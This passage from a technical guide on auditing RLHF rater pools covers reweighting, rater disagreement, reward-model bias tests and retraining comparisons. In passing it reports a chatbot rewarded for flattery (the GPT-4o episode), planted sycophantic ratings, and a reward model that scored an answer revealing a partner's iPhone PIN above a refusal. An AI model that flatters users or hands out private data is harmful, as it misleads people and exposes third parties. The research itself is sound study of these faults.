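This adjustment is sensible for most items, but it can hide a strong, well-founded objection from a small group. The auditor should therefore report the raw figure and its interval alongside the adjusted figure, and ask more members of the group about any item where the two figures are far apart.

An auditor who compares many groups on many qualities will also find some gaps by chance. To see how large these gaps can be, the auditor can repeat the analysis a thousand times, shuffling the group labels among the raters each time. If the largest gap in the real data is no bigger than the largest gap in most of the shuffled datasets, it is weak evidence of a difference between groups.

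A real gap between groups may still be caused by something other than values. If a vendor hires group A in one country and group B in another, the groups may also differ in time limits, command of English and the instructions they received. The auditor should first run the earlier tests of consistency, expertise and workload, and check whether those tests removed more people from one group than another. Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits, including people who gave the same score on all five qualities.

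### Reweighting the pool

Return to the pool in which 80% of raters belong to A and 20% to B. The raw share who call the answer harmful is

$$0.8\times45\%+0.2\times65\%=49\%$$

If the chatbot's users are half A and half B, the share that represents them is

$$0.5\times45\%+0.5\times65\%=55\%$$

To get this result from the existing ratings, the developer gives each rating from A a weight of 0.625 (0.5/0.8) and each rating from B a weight of 2.5 (0.5/0.2). This changes the verdict from "not harmful" to "harmful", although the individual ratings stay the same.

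Training could make the difference much larger. Suppose the percentages were instead the shares of raters who prefer a cautious answer to a forthcoming one, and the starting model gives each half the time. With a light penalty (β = 0.1), a chatbot that fully optimized the training objective would give the cautious answer 40% of the time if trained on the raw ratings and 88% if trained on the reweighted ones.

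Reweighting can give a few raters a lot of influence. If the pool has 100 raters from A and 25 from B, the standard error of B's 65% is about 10 points, so the true figure for people like them could plausibly be from 46% to 84%. The reweighted share of 55% has a margin of error of about 10.5 points, so the true share could easily be below half. Reweighting has cut the effective sample size from 125 raters to 80. Recruiting another 75 people from B would remove the need for weights and cut the margin to about 7 points.

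Weighting also can't add views that nobody in the pool holds. If all 25 raters from B are young graduates who do online work, counting them 2.5 times makes the pool look more like the users on paper but also gives young graduates more influence. Matching more traits at once leaves fewer raters in each combination. A practical rule is to weight on the few traits that changed the ratings in the test, cap the largest weights and recruit more raters from the groups that reach the cap.

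Some of those traits may be sensitive. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, questions about life online, such as whether a rater had been a target of abuse, improved predictions as much as demographic data did. A developer might be able to ask about relevant experience and collect less information about race, sexuality or religion. But it could use the answers to weight the ratings only if it knew how common those experiences are among its users.

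### Broader pools

Developers can also start with a wider pool. The best-known public example is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which was designed to show researchers who provides "human" feedback. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. They include 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the project ran 33 national studies so that countries with many online workers wouldn't dominate.

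Participants first described their background and values and wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot. They were then asked to hold six conversations, two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial where they live. Every score links to the profile of the person who gave it. *PRISM-X*, which studies personalised chatbots, uses the dataset because few others have this combination.

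Participants mostly agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided about whether it should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Despite its breadth, PRISM includes only English speakers and over-represents White, Western and educated people. It also can't fully replace the test described above, because participants wrote their own prompts. If older people score answers lower, they may be stricter, or they may have asked harder questions. Some individuals' scores were also unstable in the previous analysis of repeated answers.

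A broad pool of raters is of little use if all the answers they choose between reflect the same values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on her faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model only produces secular replies, raters cannot show which kind they prefer.

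To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to express different values, such as tradition or individual freedom, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then collected answers to the same 60 everyday prompts from 21 language models. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

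On average, only 15% of sets of four answers generated in the usual way included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. An AI judge classified the answers and was right 80–91% of the time on examples with known labels, so the 15% and 60% figures are approximate.

PRISM's original answers came from 21 models, but training on them couldn't reliably steer a model towards each of the values in the survey. Training worked much better on sets of deliberately varied answers from a single model. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. It includes more than 2,500 sets of answers with judgements from at least ten people each, so it is better suited than PRISM to comparing groups on the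 same items. An audit of a rater pool should check whether the answers differed enough to give raters a real choice.

### Whose judgement should count

Reweighting requires a target population, and the ratings can't supply one. Suppose B makes up 10% of the public but half of the chatbot's users, and that the disputed answer is about people in B. The same ratings then support different conclusions:

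| Whose judgement counts | Weight of B | Share calling the answer harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 10% | 47% |
| The raters as hired | 20% | 49% |
| The users | 50% | 55% |
| The people the answer is about | 100% | 65% |

The argument for having users rate answers is that they receive the answers and know what they need. But a chatbot used by a billion people can also harm people who never use it through what it says about them, and users may reward flattery, as the GPT-4o episode suggests. Drawing raters from the general public addresses the first problem, but the majority in a representative sample will still outvote a small minority whenever they disagree.

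Fleisig and colleagues therefore argue for giving special attention to the people a statement targets, because they bear the harm and are likely to know the most about it. A slur that most raters don't recognise may be obvious to the group it insults. But members of a group often disagree, so someone has to decide who speaks for it. Muhumuza and colleagues also want affected communities to judge such material, but they warn that reading abuse aimed at oneself is harmful work. They call for proper pay, clear warnings, mental health support and a free choice to take part.

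The answers to many questions affect several groups. Advice about stopping an antidepressant, for example, affects patients who feel patronised when a chatbot refuses to explain, patients who might relapse, and their families.

Experts' ratings should count most on questions of fact, such as whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, but not on how much risk a patient should be free to take.

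Developers can use written principles instead of polling raters on each answer. A developer can publish the principles, critics can object to a particular line, and an AI judge can apply them at low cost. But someone has to write them, and words such as "harmful" leave room for interpretation. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that an AI judge interprets such words using whatever it absorbed from its training text. In one variation, Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public, rather than the developer, selects the principles.

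Coyne argues that much of this dispute comes from confusion about what raters are for. They might extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide, like a small legislature.

The right pool depends on the role the raters play. A developer that wants raters to extend its own judgement can reasonably choose people who agree with it, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and has no reason to seek a representative sample. A developer that wants evidence needs raters with relevant expertise for questions of fact and a cross-section of the community for questions about its standards. If the raters are meant to have authority, they need to be a random or representative group, and the developer has to be willing to accept decisions it dislikes.

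If a developer recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes people who disagree with its staff, the remaining raters are no longer a cross-section. The developer may also appear to have handed responsibility to the public while keeping control. Coyne sees one advantage in a developer openly relying on its own judgement, because everyone then knows whom to blame.

He proposes dividing the work by question. For the antidepressant answer, the developer could choose the tone, while doctors would still check the facts and a representative group would decide how much to tell the patient.

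Somebody must then decide how much each part counts when the public would rather withhold an accurate answer. Coyne acknowledges that his scheme doesn't settle this. An auditor can't either, but can report the result under each plausible target, as in the table above. If the verdict is the same under every target, the developer can act without resolving the dispute. If the verdicts differ, the developer should say whose judgement it followed and why.

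## Tracing a rating bias into the trained model

Suppose the tests so far show that a pool of raters picks the more confident of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, and that the chatbot trained on their ratings sounds overconfident. The raters' preference could explain this only if it passed into the reward model and from there into the chatbot, and it could have weakened at either step. The chatbot may also have sounded just as confident before anyone rated its answers.

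Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences can closely match how raters rank conflicting principles, but that RLHF may not carry those priorities over to the chatbot. An auditor should therefore test the reward model and the chatbot separately.

### Matched answers

The reward model is easier to test because it returns a number for any text. The auditor prepares pairs of answers that differ in one feature and compares their scores. To test for a bias toward confidence, the auditor can remove the hedges from an answer without changing its claims. To test for length, they can pad a short answer with restatements, and for political slant, they can use two answers that argue opposite sides of a question at the same length and in the same tone. If the developer used DPO and has no separate reward model, the auditor can calculate each answer's implied reward from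 how much training changed its probability.

Suppose that over 400 pairs, the confident version scores 0.30 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a margin of error of about 0.15. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.30 gives the confident answer a 57% chance of winning. The raters chose the confident answer 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41, so the reward model has picked up roughly three-quarters of their bias. For reward models that use other scales, the auditor should divide the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps, which gives an effect size of 0.2 in this example.

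Rewriting an answer can have unintended effects, such as making it read awkwardly, which may by itself lower the score. The auditor should therefore also score rewrites that leave the tested feature unchanged. If these rewrites lower an answer's score by 0.10, the true gap in the example is closer to 0.40.

### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) applied this kind of test to African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took prompts and answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and removed the programming questions. They translated the rest into African American Language using software rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, then scored both versions with 17 reward models.

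All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Their accuracy at identifying the better answer also fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model gave a refusal the higher score when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

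Results were much less consistent for texts written by people. The researchers compared scores for real examples of African American Language, largely from social media, with scores for mainstream versions that people had written. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts, so they were unlike what the reward models had been trained to score. Still, the contrast suggests that awkward software translations caused part of the penalty in the first test. Scoring mainstream answers with a similar number of arbitrary misspellings would help separate the effect of dialect from that of awkwardness.

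The models also scored answers in mainstream English higher when the prompt was in African American Language. Whether that is a fault depends on what users want. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The experiment doesn't show that raters caused any of this. The researchers found that African American Language was under-represented in preference datasets, which they consider a plausible partial explanation for the lower accuracy. If they are right, part of the problem is which texts people rated, and recruiting different raters for the same texts wouldn't fix that part.

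### Opinions

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every answer option for 493 questions from American opinion polls. Elle converted the scores into percentages with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that handles more than two answers, then measured how close these percentages came to the survey answers of 60 social groups.

The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group didn't reliably bring it closer to that group. The models differed widely, however, on tests of stereotypes. One model, UltraRM, scored stereotyped sentences higher for every social group, while others showed no such pattern.

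A reward model that favors no answer would also match some groups better than others. Suppose it scores four ordered options equally, so that each gets 25%. A group whose members split evenly has an alignment of 1, the maximum, while a group that splits 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% has an alignment of 0.63. Part of the stable ranking may reflect how divided each group is, regardless of what its members believe. The link to raters is also weak, because UltraRM was trained partly on AI feedback. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so the ranking may differ for newer reward models.

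### Agreement with different groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used people's judgements of chatbot answers instead of their opinions. They turned each PRISM participant's scores into choices between pairs of answers and counted how often each of nine reward models made the same choices as the participant. For each of nine traits, they reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. Depending on the model, the gap was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for location and 1 to 6 for gender.

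Chance alone produces a larger gap between the highest and lowest groups when a trait has more groups. If true agreement is the same in every group and each group's figure has a standard error of 3 points, the expected gap is about 5 points for three groups and 9 points for ten. The researchers compared three genders but ten religious categories when they scored answers by group. Their significance tests suggest that the differences by religion and location are real for most of the models, but those tests assume that the comparisons are independent, and each participant supplied many of them.

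A reward model's measured agreement can also differ between two groups because one group rates less consistently. Suppose the model matches both groups' true preferences 75% of the time, but one group records its preferences correctly in 90% of ratings and the other in 80%. Measured agreement would be 70% for the first group and 65% for the second. PRISM included no hidden repeats to detect this inconsistency.

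Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven global distribution of raters may explain the pattern, but they had no records of who the raters were. Two of their models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, have the same base model but learned from different preference datasets, and their gaps for religion were 15 and 10 points. The preference data may explain the 5-point difference, but so could other differences in training.

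In a second test, the researchers had language models answer controversial questions as members of each group, then scored the answers. Non-religious answers scored higher than those written for any religion. However, a group's answers might have scored low because the language models caricatured its views. The researchers also tried to repair two reward models by training them to score such answers equally. The average agreement gap fell from just under 6 points to just over 3, but the models lost between 3 and 11 points in each of RewardBench's four categories.

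### Listing what the ratings reward

Matched answers reveal only the biases that somebody thought to test. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to search for others. It starts with the preference data (pairs of answers and the raters' choices) and has three steps:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair.
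2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model uses only that description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if the labels correlate with it.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The result is a list of features, how common they are and how strongly they go with winning or losing:

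| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | States definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

The last row shows why someone has to read the examples. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the result, since three-quarters of the raters in Community Alignment place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down the topic everywhere, including where it is relevant.

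If the dataset includes rater IDs, the same regression can estimate each rater's preferences. In Community Alignment, most people preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

The features recover about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss some preferences. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the lists of numbers are unlikely to capture correctness. The method therefore can't show whether raters reward well-written answers that are wrong.

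Movva and colleagues then selected up to 1,000 Arena comparisons in which raters had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, reversed those choices and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities hardly changed. Because the researchers altered only those choices, this is good evidence that the ratings had made the reward model unsafe. Paid raters may behave differently from Arena's users.

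Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start with a prepared list of traits. Their software can also propose new traits using the method in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), which compresses preference data into written principles. For each pair of answers, an AI judge marks which one shows a trait more. The software compares these marks with the raters' choices and calculates

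$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{share of pairs in which the trait differs}$$

Here κ is agreement beyond chance. If one answer is clearly more confident in 60% of pairs, and raters pick it in 65% of those, κ is (0.65 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.30 and the strength is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. In Arena's general data, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10).

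The software can also compare raters who judged the same answers. In MultiPref, the strength for longer answers was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert ratings, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. If nearly every pair differed in length, experts picked the longer answer about 65% of the time and non-experts about 68%. This fits the idea that non-experts rely more on appearance, but the difference is small, and longer answers may sometimes have been better.

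An auditor can check the trained chatbot's answers and those of other chatbots for the same list of traits. If the raters rewarded confidence and the chatbot is unusually confident, the two findings are consistent. Both could also contain the same error, because the same AI judge labels the traits in each case.

### Tracing a fault to particular ratings

Influence functions estimate how a reward model would change if one rating counted slightly more. The auditor needs the reward model, its training data and a small trusted set of comparisons with reliable choices. Each rating *i* gets a score:

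$$I_i = -\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The term $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how rating *i* pushes the reward model's parameters. $H$ measures how tightly the rest of the data constrain those parameters, and $\nabla L$ describes how changing them would affect the error on the trusted set. A positive score means that giving the rating more weight would increase that error. If the record includes rater numbers, the auditor can add up each rater's scores. A rater who supplied 4% of the ratings but 20% of the harmful influence is worth investigating.

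Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions by planting biased ratings in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They reversed 6.6% of choices to favour longer answers and, in a separate experiment, 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. A planted rating had a higher influence score than an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing.

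They then looked for errors in the original ratings. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious ratings to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But they judged 38 of the suspicious ratings to be correct and the other 15 to be ties, so an auditor should send flagged ratings for review instead of deleting them.

The method depends heavily on the trusted set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but when Min and colleagues took the trusted set from another dataset, the success rate for detecting planted ratings fell to 62%. The trusted set also reflects the values of the people who created it. If they dislike long answers, the method will flag raters who prefer long answers for good reasons. The researchers also used influence scores to bring a non-expert's ratings closer to an expert's, but both raters were simulated.

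Influence scores are approximations, and their error may grow with the size of the model. To confirm that the suspected ratings caused a bias, the developer has to remove or correct them and train the model again.

### The retraining comparison

The most direct way to find out whether a pool of raters changes a model is to train separate models on ratings from different pools and compare how they answer new prompts. The pools must judge the same answers to the same prompts under the same instructions, and each training run must use the same starting model and settings.

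Two models trained on ratings from different pools would differ somewhat even if the pools had identical values. Part of the difference comes from the random seeds that determine things like the order of the training data. Training several models per pool with different seeds and averaging the results reduces this effect. It doesn't remove the effect of who happened to be in each pool, because all the models for a pool are trained on ratings from the same people.

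To measure how much two models differ by chance, the developer can combine the two pools and randomly split the raters into two new groups of the original sizes. Any difference between models trained on these groups' ratings is due to chance. All of a rater's ratings should stay in the same group. Otherwise, that rater's habits would affect both models and make the chance difference look too small.

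Suppose 100 raters in each pool judge the same 10,000 pairs. Models trained on pool A's ratings give the cautious answer to 61% of new prompts, and models trained on pool B's ratings give it to 54%. The developer repeats the comparison with 19 random splits and finds gaps of 0 to 4 points. If the pools were alike, the 7-point gap would be the largest of the 20 only one time in 20. If some random splits had produced gaps of 8 points, the 7-point gap would be weak evidence that the pools differ.

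With five seeds for each model, this takes 200 training runs, so a developer would probably use a small model. The developer could also save money by first training only reward models, comparing them on matched answers, and training chatbots only if the reward models differ. However, a bias too weak to detect in the scores could still grow during later training.

People from outside both pools should judge the final answers without knowing which model wrote them. Judges from pool A may share the tastes that shaped model A. An AI judge may have tastes of its own, which is one reason it is hard to interpret the differences between the models that Ali and colleagues trained on different groups' ratings.

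If the gap is larger than those from the random splits, changing the pool changed how this model responds to these prompts. The cause could still be the raters' expertise or working hours, so the developer should match the pools on both before attributing the gap to the raters' values.

### Do raters' traits pass through neutral content?

Raters might shape a model's opinions even when they judge only everyday conversations. Researchers at Stanford tested this by training four copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with DPO on ratings from PRISM participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used about 600 pairs per country and left out conversations that participants started in order to discuss values or controversial subjects.

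The researchers then compared each model's answers on international opinion surveys with those of people in the four countries. They found no reliable sign that a model moved towards the opinions of the country whose raters had trained it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the British and American models were about 0.02 closer to their own country than to the others on average. The Chilean and Mexican models were 0.03 and 0.02 further away. All four differences were within the margin of error.

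The American and British models wrote in slightly different styles. Three of the 22 features compared differed reliably. The American model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. With 22 features, about one such difference would arise by chance. A program that tried to tell the two models' answers apart was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

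The experiment does not support the idea that opinions pass through neutral content, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. Six hundred pairs may be too few to overcome what the starting model had already learned. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so the countries' data differed in content as well as in raters. With only one model per country, we cannot tell whether the difference in colon use was larger than it would be between models trained on two random groups of Americans.

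### What the starting model contributes

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of a reward model's values come from that earlier training. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked every possible one-word answer by its score. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower.

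The researchers found the same contrast in the Llama and Gemma models before any reward training. It was also present in the versions that had only been pretrained, so the companies' raters can't have been its original source.

Christian and colleagues tested whether ratings would erase the difference by training reward models from both starting points on the same preference data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. The Llama and Gemma models came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method may preserve more of the starting model.

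One-word answers differ greatly from a chatbot's usual work, and the training experiments covered only two kinds of value in models of two or three billion parameters. Even so, the results show that a reward model can have a preference that no rater expressed. An auditor should therefore run the matched-answer test on the starting model too. If the starting model gives the confident answer 58% of the time and the finished chatbot does so 60% of the time, the ratings added little to the habit. They also didn't correct it, which may still be a problem with the pool.

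Repeating the retraining comparison from a second starting model separates the two influences. The percentages below are invented shares of confident answers:

| Starting model | Trained on pool A | Trained on pool B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 52% |
| Second | 49% | 42% |

Here the choice of rater pool makes a difference of 7 or 8 points, and the choice of starting model makes a difference of 10 or 11. A developer worried about overconfidence would gain more from changing the starting model than from changing the rater pool.

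### Written principles and AI feedback

A developer's instructions to raters can bias a model in the same way as the raters' own tastes. InstructGPT's hedging may be an example, since Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions contributed to it. To separate the two causes, the developer can have the same raters judge the same answers under different instructions, then train a model on each set of judgments. If the hedging disappears when the instructions change, recruiting new raters isn't the remedy.

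AI feedback makes a bias even harder to trace. GPT-4-Turbo favoured long answers at least as strongly as any of the human raters in MultiPref, so a chatbot trained on both kinds of feedback could have learned to be wordy from either. The AI judge's own preference for length may have come from an earlier pool of raters. A developer can add to the retraining comparison a third model trained on the AI judge's choices for the same pairs.

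Written principles don't settle this, because something has to decide between them when they conflict. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that, in its early use of a constitution, the model drew one principle at a time to compare two answers. The balance between caution and helpfulness would then depend partly on how many principles favoured each. The auditor can test this by changing only the list of principles.

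### The case of "delve"

After ChatGPT appeared, the word "delve" suddenly became more common in scientific writing. A popular explanation is that ChatGPT's frequent use of it came from raters in African countries, where the word is supposedly more common in formal English. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have studied where the words that chatbots overuse come from. Their first paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), considered human feedback a plausible source, but its experiment suggested that people may react to "delve" differently than to other overused words.

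Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first compared Llama before and after post-training. They had both versions continue the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words before post-training and 51.4 times afterwards. This suggests that post-training caused the increase, but Llama's post-training included instruction tuning and safety work as well as training on human preferences.

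They then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. Participants chose between two versions of an abstract, one with many of the words that had become more common and one with few. After the researchers removed careless work, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of these words. If the choices were independent, the margin of error is about 1.5 points.

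So raters of this kind seem to have a slight preference for such words, which training can enlarge. At β = 0.1, training on this preference would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. That is far less than the 84-fold rise in "nuanced", but the figures aren't directly comparable because the first concerns whole abstracts and the second a single word.

The experiment doesn't show that African raters put "delve" into ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing "delve" or other notorious words because many people had come to dislike them. They recruited nobody from the United States or Europe, so raters there might have the same preference. They also didn't train a model on the choices. To test the claim, researchers would need to have African and American raters judge the same pairs, some with "delve" and some without, and then compare how often the retrained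 models use the word. Even a clear result would apply only to the raters and models in the test unless OpenAI disclosed who rated ChatGPT's answers.

### What each pattern of results means

The table assumes that the tests were large enough to detect a bias that matters.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The raters have the bias, but the reward model doesn't | The bias didn't survive reward training. Another reward model might still learn it. |
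| The raters and the reward model have it, but the chatbot doesn't | Later training or other feedback kept it out of the chatbot's behaviour. |
| The reward model has it, but the raters don't | Look at the starting model, AI feedback and how the reward model generalises. |
| The starting model has it as strongly as the finished chatbot | The raters needn't have caused it, but their ratings didn't correct it. |
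| The raters, reward model and chatbot all have it, but the starting model doesn't | The raters are a likely source. Instructions and AI feedback remain possible. |
| Correcting the suspect ratings and retraining removes it | Those ratings helped to cause it in this model. Why the raters made them is a separate question. |
| Models trained on different pools differ no more than models trained on random splits | The test found no effect of the pool. A smaller effect than the random gaps could exist. |
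| Models trained on different pools differ more than that, but only according to an AI judge | The models differ, but the judge's own tastes may decide which looks better. |
| Outside judges find the same difference, with several seeds and starting models | Changing the pool changes the model's behaviour on this kind of prompt. |
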